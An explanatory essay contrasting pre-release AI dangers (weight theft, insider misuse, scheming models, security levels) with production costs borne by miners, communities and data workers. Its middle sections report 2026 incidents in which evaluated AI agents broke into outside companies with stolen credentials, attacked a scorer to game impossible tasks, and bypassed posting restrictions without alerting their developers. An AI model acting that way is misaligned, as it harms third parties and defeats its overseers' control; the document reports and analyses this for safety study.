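# Two Ways Building AI Can Do Harm: Dangers Before Release and Costs to Workers, Communities and the Environment

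## Two ways in which building an AI system can do harm

A modern AI model is a computer program that learns its task from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The largest models write text and software, analyse images and answer questions on almost any subject. Building one takes minerals, computer chips, electricity, water, enormous amounts of other people's writing and pictures, and a good deal of human labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of the data, labour and computing power for a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

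Most checks on AI systems cover what happens once people use them. Some researchers think this starts too late, though for different reasons. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues wanted checks to also cover mining, low-paid labour and energy use, in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (2024). The evaluation nonprofit METR warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a powerful model can endanger the public while its developer is still training it or merely storing it.

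Thomas and colleagues wrote about extractive harm, which is a burden that making AI places on workers, communities, environments or data sources while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. METR wrote about pre-deployment process risk, which is the chance that a model's capabilities lead to harm to people outside its developer (the company that trains it), through events that begin while the developer is training, testing, storing or internally using the model.

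### The two research fields

AI ethics studies how AI systems affect people, and especially whom they harm through discrimination, surveillance, and working worse for some groups than for others. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats AIES and FAccT, two conferences that date from 2018, as the field's main venues. One of the field's best-known papers, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, covers the harms of ever larger language models, from bias to energy use. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) recounts that Timnit Gebru co-wrote that paper while co-leading Google's ethical AI team, and that Google then ousted her.

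Research on the costs of production is a small part of this field. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) lists harms drawn from 172 articles and frameworks. It defines harm by what follows from a system's "deployment and operation in the world", so the harm done by a mine falls outside its definition. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, reports that only 1% of the well-being studies it covers deal with the social effects of producing the computing itself.

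AI safety is the study of how capable AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Its researchers worry that people could misuse models or steal copies of them. They also worry about misalignment, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people running it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the field as mainly anticipatory and focused on risks that come from what models can do. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so much of the newest work appears as preprints and blog posts.

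Many people work on both AI safety and AI ethics. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shalaleh Rismani, whose work on AI ethics is cited above, both helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There is also a professional body called the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Even so, over 80% of research collaborations stay inside one field, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025).

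### From the mine to the customer

Bengio and colleagues start their account of the stages of building a model with data collection, while Thomas and colleagues start with resource extraction. This section follows the longer account because it includes every stage in the shorter one, and uses a large language model from no particular company as its example. The stages overlap in practice, and developers go back and forth between some of them.

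**Minerals.** Chips and batteries need cobalt, lithium, silicon and other raw materials. An ethics researcher would point to child labour. The Democratic Republic of Congo accounts for more than 70% of cobalt mining worldwide, and Thomas and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 40,000 children work in the industry there. The estimate covers all cobalt, and AI accounts for only part of the demand. They also acknowledge that many of the same harms occur in making laptops. A safety researcher would have no safety concern to report at this stage, because there is no model yet whose capabilities anyone could misuse.

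**Chips.** Factories turn the refined materials into the specialised processors that run AI models. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, includes toxic chemical exposure and waste among the harms of this step. Manufacturing the chips poses none of the dangers that safety researchers study. They do care who gets the chips, because access to them determines who can train a powerful model, but that concern is about later stages.

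A data centre is a building full of networked computers, which need power and usually water for cooling. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) reports that data centres take around 20% of the metered electricity supply in Ireland and 25% in Virginia, and that some are in dry areas despite their need for water. The electricity shares cover all computing, not just AI. An ethics researcher would ask what the people who live nearby lose and what they get in return. A safety researcher starts to take an interest here too, but only in the building's security, because it will one day hold a finished model that someone may steal if it is poorly protected.

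**Data collection.** Developers gather text, pictures and other material, much of it from the internet. An ethics researcher would object that companies sometimes take people's data without their knowledge or meaningful consent. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* repeats this complaint, and novelists have sued OpenAI for training models on their books without permission. A safety researcher would worry about what the model might learn from the data, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that careful filtering can help with both concerns, by reducing copyright and privacy violations and by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

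**Data work.** People are paid to label, write, rank or filter much of the data used to train AI systems. Most of them, Tubaro writes, work through digital platforms that treat them as independent providers, without the usual protections of labour law, and the work increasingly goes to countries where labour is cheap. An ethics researcher would see harm in these conditions, while a safety researcher would worry about the content of the labels. Developers often use workers' ratings as a reward signal, so the model learns to produce whatever the raters scored highly. If the ratings don't accurately reflect what the developer wants, the model can learn the wrong behaviour.

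A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the model works through examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it will do better. Bengio and colleagues describe a first phase that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model a broad base of knowledge. A second phase refines its behaviour, partly using ratings from data workers. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run it.

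Training uses a lot of electricity. Tubaro cites a 2019 estimate that training a single large language model could emit as much greenhouse gas as five cars over their lifetimes. A team at Google later predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. Tubaro replies that this prediction leaves out too much, since emissions almost double when one counts what data centres do before and after training. Safety researchers have different concerns about this stage. Models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted, even with full knowledge of how the developer set up the training, and from this stage on, their weights can be stolen.

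An **evaluation** tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In red teaming, a common kind of evaluation, testers try to provoke the model into harmful output. Tubaro counts red teaming as data work, so an ethics researcher would ask about the testers' pay and job security, just as for the people who label data. A safety researcher would worry that a test could go wrong and do real damage. This happened in 2026, when models under evaluation at OpenAI and at Anthropic broke into other companies' systems, as Michigan Public reported in *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

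**Internal use.** A developer's own staff and systems use a model before outsiders get it, and sometimes outsiders never do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this period lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the company announced it. The paper also counts versions of public models from which the developer has removed the safety filters. A model in internal use may have access to the company's code, its training machinery and even its own weights, so a safety researcher would name sabotage as a danger, either by the model itself or by an employee who misuses it.

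Outsiders mostly can't tell how well developers guard against this. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) suspect that internal systems run under fewer safety constraints than public ones, but they call the idea speculative because companies release so little information. Ethics researchers concerned with production have little to add about this stage. Internal use does consume more electricity, but a question takes the same amount of power whether an employee or a customer asks it. Thomas and colleagues' map of harms has no separate category for internal use.

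**Release**, which many sources call deployment, is the point at which people outside the developer can use the model. A release can be limited to some users. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to offer it generally. Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety study harms after release. An ethics researcher might find that a system built on the model distributes loans or jobs unfairly, and a safety researcher might find that the model helps criminals attack computer networks.

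Ethics and safety researchers both find problems at several of the middle stages of building an AI system. Only ethics researchers focus on mining and chip-making, and almost only safety researchers focus on internal use. Even at the stages they share, the two groups rarely have the same problem in mind. At a data centre, for example, ethics researchers are concerned about the neighbours' water and safety researchers about break-ins.

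### Harm, risk and what to call them

A harm, in the ordinary sense, is a setback to someone, such as an injury, a polluted well or a stolen file. A risk is a chance of such a setback. Bengio and colleagues also include severity, defining risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", so a small chance of a catastrophe can count for more than a near-certain nuisance.

"Extractive harm" and "pre-deployment process risk" each involve both harm and risk, although the phrases suggest that ethics researchers study harms and safety researchers study risks. A miner who has never been hurt at work still risks injury. The companies that the OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into were harmed, and in one of the Anthropic cases, according to Michigan Public, the model took several hundred rows of data. The difference is one of emphasis, because much of the case about production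 rests on harm that has already happened, while much of the case about dangerous models rests on harm that might happen.

Both phrases are descriptive labels rather than settled terms, so a reader who searches for them will not find two established literatures under those names. Safety sources usually speak of risks from internal use or internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), for example, sorts them into misuse, misalignment and security risks. This usage can confuse readers, because it treats a model used internally as already deployed. In "pre-deployment process risk", "deployment" means only release, so internal use counts as pre-deployment.

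Ethics sources use the terms "upstream" harms, "hidden" harms and harms in the supply chain, which is the whole sequence of activities that supplies a model's inputs. The word "extractive" comes from mining. *Scrapyard AI* (2026) says that "extractivism" once referred only to digging up minerals such as lithium and cobalt, but now also covers the mass harvesting of data, labour and indigenous knowledge. Calling a cost extractive is also an accusation, and not every cost of production deserves it. Under the definition, a cost that falls on people who also receive most of the benefit is still real, but it is not an extractive harm.

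Extractive harm and pre-deployment process risk both concern harm that can start before a product goes on sale. That timing alone is a weak connection, since many unrelated things happen before a sale. Do the two concepts have anything else in common?

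## Dangers that arise before a model is released

If a fire at a data centre killed people before the developer released the model stored there, it would not be a pre-deployment process risk, because the fire would have nothing to do with the model's abilities and could just as easily happen at a data centre that stored bank records.

A pre-deployment process risk may cause harm long after release. Suppose a thief copies a model in March, the developer releases it in June, and the thief uses the stolen copy for an attack in December. The attack still counts as this kind of harm because the events that led to it began before release.

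### How outsiders could come to harm

The most familiar danger is theft. For a theft to harm anyone besides the developer, the model has to be capable of something dangerous, the thief has to get past the developer's security and copy the weights, and someone has to find enough specialised chips to run the model and then misuse it. Safety training, which makes a public model refuse dangerous requests, would offer little protection by then because whoever holds the weights can remove it, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves do not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage companies to act responsibly.

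A thief could also steal the methods for building a model instead of the model itself. RAND, an American research institute, considers methods harder to protect. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen weights, though, because the thief would still have to pay to train a model.

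Employees and contractors can misuse a model without breaking in. An insider can harm the public this way only if that person wants to do harm, the model adds something to what they could do anyway, and the company's monitoring misses it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why a model may add more for staff than for customers. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and some can rewrite the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour. A customer with the same intentions would face refusals, filters and usage logs.

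A model can cause harm that nobody intended. For this to happen, training would have to leave the model with a tendency to do things its developer did not want. The model would also need access to something important, such as the internet or the company's code, and the developer would have to fail to stop it in time. The model could hurt outsiders directly, by attacking another company's computers, or indirectly, by quietly spoiling the safety research that later models depend on.

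Finally, a developer may not notice a dangerous ability when it first appears. The ability does no damage by itself, but a developer that underestimates a model will probably guard it too lightly and give it too much access, which makes theft, misuse and misbehaviour more likely.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild case of these dangers, involving a model that could work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Once staff began using it, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only in an internal chat channel.

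OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited it. The post harmed nobody and arguably helped the contest. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, added closer monitoring and then let a limited number of staff use it again.

### Why tests on the eve of release come too late

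When METR made its argument in January 2025, many developers' safety policies centred on testing models shortly before release. METR accepted that such tests suit most products. Car makers crash-test their cars and toy makers check for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to customers, who face it only once the product is on sale.

METR argued that a powerful AI model is a different sort of product because merely possessing one or using it internally can create externalities, an economist's term for costs that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its price leaves out. If someone steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital, the patients may never have been the developer's customers or even heard of the company.

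A test run after months of internal use cannot prevent misuse during those months, and it comes too late to catch a model misbehaving in training. The model's weights are also worth stealing as soon as training produces them, and a test of the model's behaviour does not measure how well the developer guards them.

METR concludes that training a model is "much less reversible" than using it. A developer can withdraw a public model if customers misuse it, or end internal use if staff misuse it. But if the developer stops training, the weights still exist, and someone may steal them even if nobody is using the model.

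That conclusion needs some qualification, because a developer could delete the weights, which would end the danger of theft if nobody had copied them. In practice, few companies would want to destroy something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they would still know how to build the model again. Use is not fully reversible either, since withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already helped someone do. A capable model therefore still needs protection for as long as it exists. METR compares this to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where governments require strict security long before anyone uses the finished product.

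METR also objects to developers keeping models secret until release. A developer that does this exposes the public to a risk without their knowledge or consent, whether or not that exposure is itself a harm. METR wants developers to disclose their precautions and let independent experts examine them.

METR would keep testing models before release, but it wants developers to start testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before staff use a model widely. It also wants them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to secure their existing model weights before building anything more powerful. These recommendations apply only to models capable of serious harm. METR's post gave no example of a model that had harmed outsiders before its release, so in early 2025 the argument rested on reasoning about what could happen.

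### What happens inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, published later that year by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an economic reason to expect developers to keep more of their best models for internal use. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most valuable staff. A developer with a model that could do their work might earn more by using it to help build the next model than by selling it, which would let competitors use it too. Each model would then speed up work on its successor, and the leading company would pull further ahead.

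Apollo worries about two outcomes. The first is loss of control, which could happen if a developer hands its research to a model that is "scheming", meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developer does not share. Such a model could gather resources and shape its successors while appearing to do its job. The second is a concentration of power. Even if the model does exactly what the company wants, the company could become so powerful, with so little outside scrutiny, that democratic institutions can no longer hold it in check.

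Both scenarios depend on forecasts about highly advanced systems, and in 2025 Apollo relied heavily on predictions by the heads of AI companies. The economic premise already has some support. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. But writing code differs from directing research, and a company could automate most of its programming without losing control.

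Delaney and colleagues turned these worries into a scheme that companies could use for risk reports. They distinguish two sources of danger, a model that misbehaves and an insider with bad intentions, and look for means, motive and opportunity in each. A model's means are its skills, for example at programming. Evidence about its motives comes from past misbehaviour and from staged situations that tempt it to break the rules. Its opportunity depends on what it has permission to do and how closely people watch it. For an insider, the company would look at how much the model adds to what public models offer, how the company vets its staff, and who has access to the model.

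According to the scheme, harm requires means, motive and opportunity together, so a developer that reliably removes one of them can tolerate the other two. The scheme covers sabotage of the company's own research, direct use of the model for something like a biological weapon, and unauthorised copying of the weights. Delaney and colleagues leave out honest mistakes, such as faulty code on a task that is too hard for the model. They also say little about outside hackers, because theft remains a risk after release and a model in internal use is probably no easier to steal than one on public sale.

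Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example of why the internal period matters. Anthropic decided not to offer the model for general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, including major operating systems and browsers. Yet people inside the company could already use it between 24 February 2026 and its announcement on 7 April, and some versions lacked the usual safeguards. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models, information about Mythos Preview became public sooner than Anthropic intended only because the company had misconfigured its publishing software.

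Releasing a model sooner is not necessarily safer, because developers use the time before release to test it and build safeguards. A company that hurried through this work would expose the public to dangers it had not tested for.

### How well developers protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), introduced a scale that people in the field now use to discuss weight security. The scale ranks a developer's defences by the strongest attackers they would be likely to stop. The definitions below follow the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

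| Security level | Attacks that the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort |
| 3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as those of powerful states |
| 5 | Most operations to which the very best of those organisations give top priority |

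The definition of level 5 is more cautious than the others, requiring only that a developer could "plausibly" claim such protection. A developer can move up a level by slowing a thief down, without blocking every route. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to get from level 3 towards level 4 by checking a model's outputs, so that smuggling out the weights would take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

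How much security a model needs depends on what it can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind, which uses a similar scale. It recommends level 2 for a model that could help substantially with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. The cyberattack recommendation is odd because level 2 would not be expected to stop well-resourced states, which Google DeepMind notes might want such a model. Google DeepMind also insists that the whole field adopt level 4 together, presumably because a company that adopted it alone would fall behind.

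Outsiders can only estimate which level developers have reached. In May 2025, Thiergart, who helps run an industry group on weight security called the SL5 Task Force, thought most leading developers were somewhere between levels 2 and 3, with some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at about level 3 in 2026. If both estimates are right, a typical leading developer could probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined state. Its security would have improved only modestly during a year in which models became much better at hacking.

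The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a developer's weights as of December 2025. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, which is different from copying the model. The lack of confirmed thefts is somewhat encouraging, but thieves may not have tried, may have failed, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing.

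Level 5 is still a plan. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, want developers to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. Their design would cut the developer's most sensitive network off from the outside world and physically limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A company cannot add these protections quickly, because they affect how it constructs buildings and which chips it buys.

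The draft also classifies a misaligned model as an insider threat, but does not yet include defences designed specifically for one. The incidents that became public in the summer of 2026 mostly involved that kind of threat.

### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, meaning each copy could use software tools and work through many steps without a person directing it. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents off the public internet.

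The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) traces warning signs before the July break-in to training runs in May. On 13 May, an agent that was missing a file used somebody else's login credential to search for it on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents in other research work used six such credentials to create a project on Hugging Face's site, again without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the 26 May episode was connected to the break-in.

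On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about one of the hacking evaluations. Staff investigated and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and they shut it down. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its computing infrastructure, and took credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. Agents also altered one of the company's private repositories, but the change never reached a released product.

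Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. According to KQED, the company wrote that the attack matched "the 'agentic attacker' scenario the industry has been forecasting". The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI staff traced the attack to their own models only after another internal alarm on 19 July. They told Hugging Face on 20 July, ten days after the first of its credentials had appeared on the agents' message board, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

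OpenAI then shut down the research model that had done most of the work, stopped training it and moved its weights to restricted storage. OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and teamwork and had never meant to release it, so a rule that required tests only before release would not have applied. This strongly supports METR's argument. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did become a public product, but the copies in the evaluation ran without the public version's filters.

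The incident also complicates METR's advice to test earlier. Measuring how dangerous a model is can involve asking it to do dangerous things, and in this incident the harm came from the test itself, so earlier tests help only if the developer can contain them.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack, and around 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

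Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could try to fool it. Their written reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside the task. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none of them alerted it.

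The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though it was one of the two models under investigation. They found no deception in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected any.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

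The causes at Anthropic were more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful software package on a public site. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application.

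The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs involved, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise. The research model, the newest of the three, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that three uncontrolled cases do not establish that newer models behave better.

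### Were the operators careless or the models dangerous?

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (2026) that people were drawing the wrong lesson from it. She wrote that OpenAI had disabled its own safeguards, set up its test badly and then presented the result as evidence of how capable its models were. She quotes the security expert Dan Guido, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

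Some people in AI ethics reached a similar view. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that basic engineering practice would have prevented the incident. Khlaaf also thinks that talk of models with a will of their own conveniently lets the company avoid blame.

Much of what OpenAI disclosed in August supports these critics. Staff had let a suspicious run continue in June. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that customers get, which could reduce their tendency to break into computer infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic judged that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure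 of the models' values. Companies benefit from such a judgement, but the facts mostly support this one.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain the incident. OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes predecessors that stopped when they met a restriction, and a sloppy test would have been much less dangerous with one of those. *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace*, a commentary from the safety side, calls the incident "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" and also blames the model's misalignment. Both explanations can be true, just as a laboratory that keeps a deadly virus in an unlocked fridge has both careless staff and a dangerous virus. The definition of pre-deployment process risk doesn't require the developer to be careful.

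The objection is stronger as an argument about remedies. Klonick wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm to third parties and security standards for internal tests, rather than the emergency shutdown powers that two members of Congress proposed the day after OpenAI's disclosure. METR had called for stronger security, better monitoring and independent scrutiny a year and a half earlier, so the two sides agree more than they appear to.

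Experts disagree about whether good engineering will be enough. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the incident, called a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra expects agents to be much more capable within six months and, if their motivations don't change, to search even harder for weaknesses. Cotra favours research and common standards that would produce models with no motivation to cheat.

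Khlaaf was talking about July 2026 and Cotra mainly about what comes next, so both could be right. Some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited were previously unknown, so routine updates would not have fixed them, but stricter isolation or stopping the run in June might well have been enough. Such measures are less certain to be enough for future models, especially while the sealed networks of level 5 exist only in a draft.

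### Does the small damage count against the theory?

Safety researchers warn about engineered pandemics, devastating cyberattacks and AI systems that nobody can control. But the known victims in 2026 lost credentials, code and some data, with no reported injuries. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing" that the attack happened autonomously. A sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone should take the larger warnings seriously.

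The damage was small partly because the agents were not trying to cause more. Axios describes one that decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", although it kept using its unauthorised access. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models and datasets, and an attacker who wanted to tamper with them could have affected many people. The losses therefore don't show how much harm agents with the same abilities could do if they had a different aim.

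The agents' aim, a good test score, also gives the sceptic some support. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about falsifying their records, they meant to deceive the automatic scorer and not the people at OpenAI. Anthropic saw no evidence in its cases of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Apollo's loss-of-control scenario requires a model that pursues a hidden aim over a long period, and nothing in these incidents demonstrates one. The incidents also did not involve an employee using a model to attack the public, or a company secretly gaining political power.

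The incidents are good evidence for the earlier steps in the theory. Models under test went beyond their instructions and got into strangers' computers, and their developers did not notice for days or months. The later steps, from a break-in to a catastrophe, still rest largely on forecasts about what more capable models will be able and inclined to do.

The small number of cases is also not very reassuring. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but developers run tests on a very large scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone. Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking after another company's disclosure. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings.

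## Costs to workers, communities and the people whose data is used

Extractive harm depends on who bears the burden of making a model and who benefits, not on what the model can do. A gas turbine powering a data centre pollutes the air just as much whether the model being trained there is useless or brilliant.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company ruins her health working eighty-hour weeks and leaves with shares worth millions of dollars. Building the model harmed her, but it would be odd to call the harm extractive, because she got a good part of the benefit. It would be reasonable to call it extractive if a data worker developed the same illness while earning a few dollars an hour.

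Writers who call a harm extractive usually also claim that the losing side had little bargaining power, and that the same pattern recurs across the supply chain, so that harms at a mine and at a labelling office are not isolated cases. They use both claims to try to explain why the benefit goes elsewhere, but neither is part of the definition. A rich suburb with good lawyers could still make a bad deal with a data centre and get the noise without any of the money, and that harm would also be extractive.

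Benefits are harder to trace than costs. Attard-Frost and Widder (2023), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, a review of 67 sources, prefer the term "value chain" to "supply chain" partly because it also covers the money and knowledge that flow back to suppliers. Workers and their families can also benefit from using the product, as when a miner's daughter studies with a free chatbot. Sahebi and Formosa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, argue that poorer countries run a significant risk of missing out on many of AI's benefits, but don't claim that these countries get nothing.

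### Where the idea comes from

In 2018 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the designer Vladan Joler published *Anatomy of an AI System*, an essay with a large diagram of what goes into an Amazon Echo, a speaker that answers spoken questions. They followed the device from lithium deposits through smelters, factories and container ships to the people who label its training data, and then to the waste dump. They calculated that a child mining in Congo would have to work non-stop for more than 700,000 years to earn what Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made in a day.

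The comparison is memorable, but it measures inequality rather than harm, since Bezos could lose half his income without any miner earning more. The essay's more lasting contribution was to examine mining, labour and data collection together, when different groups of researchers had mostly studied them separately.

Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021) widened the analysis from one gadget to the whole industry. In chapters on the earth, labour and data, Crawford argues that AI is an extractive industry that takes from all three in the same way. The book is an interpretation and does not try to estimate how much of the world's mining or badly paid work is due to AI.

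In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias described "data colonialism", in which companies treat everyday life as a raw material that is free to take, much as European empires treated other people's land. They thought collecting data was similar in purpose to conquest, since both seize a resource and build an economy on it, but they did not claim it was as violent.

The comparison with land is weak because copying a photograph leaves the original intact, whereas mining cobalt removes it from the ground. The photographer may still lose income, privacy or control over the copy. But some of the damage from a mine is plainly visible, while a critic of data collection has to show which of these losses happened.

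*The supply chain capitalism of AI* (Valdivia, 2024) describes how companies keep the benefits while the harms fall on others. The anthropologist Anna Tsing introduced the term "supply chain capitalism" in 2009, writing about firms such as Walmart and Nike. It refers to production through subcontractors that are legally independent but have to work on terms set higher up the chain. The company at the top can influence wages and working conditions without employing the workers affected.

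Valdivia applies this to Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips but relies on other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Nvidia's reporting on conflict minerals covers gold, tantalum, tin and tungsten from 259 companies. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2025) add in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* that many firms keep their suppliers' names secret. For example, the public learned that the data-labelling company Sama worked for Meta only after somebody traced the contract.

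Muldoon and colleagues also report that the top of the chain is concentrated. Nvidia has an estimated 80–95% of the market for top-end AI chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of AI chips. This gives some support to the claim about bargaining power. The claim fits labelling companies, which may have few other customers if they dislike a developer's terms, better than copper mines, which can sell to any wire manufacturer.

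### A map of the harms

Thomas and colleagues sorted the harms of AI by the stage at which they occur and by who bears them. They call a harm "collective" if it affects people as members of a fairly small group, such as a workforce or an Indigenous community, and "societal" if it affects a much larger population that shares a territory and a government.

| | Resource extraction | Resource processing | Deployment |
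|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Exploitative labour; data theft | Exploitative labour; processing data without consent | Manipulation; physical harm; unfair surveillance |
| Collective | Exploitation of marginalised or Indigenous groups and of community resources; loss of group privacy | Exploitation of marginalised or Indigenous groups; loss of group privacy | Surveillance of groups; exploitation of gig workers; discrimination |
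| Societal | Entrenched labour exploitation; depleted resources; loss of biodiversity; injury to animals; emissions | Entrenched labour exploitation; contamination; chemical waste; water use; emissions from training | Entrenched labour exploitation; wider inequality and digital divide; loss of trust in institutions; emissions from use |

Thomas and colleagues offer their map as a simple aid to thinking and acknowledge that its categories overlap. The map's first two columns contain the costs of production, while existing checks concentrate on the top right-hand corner.

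The map lists physical harm to individuals only under deployment, so it has no obvious place for a person who gets asthma from living beside a data centre's power plant. It also does not show how common or serious each harm is. Judging that takes evidence about particular cases.

### Data work

In 2025 the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and TechEquity, a campaign group, published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance, 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations, and only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

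Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of workers received any pay for such time. A worker who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits three more hours unpaid earns about $13.60 an hour.

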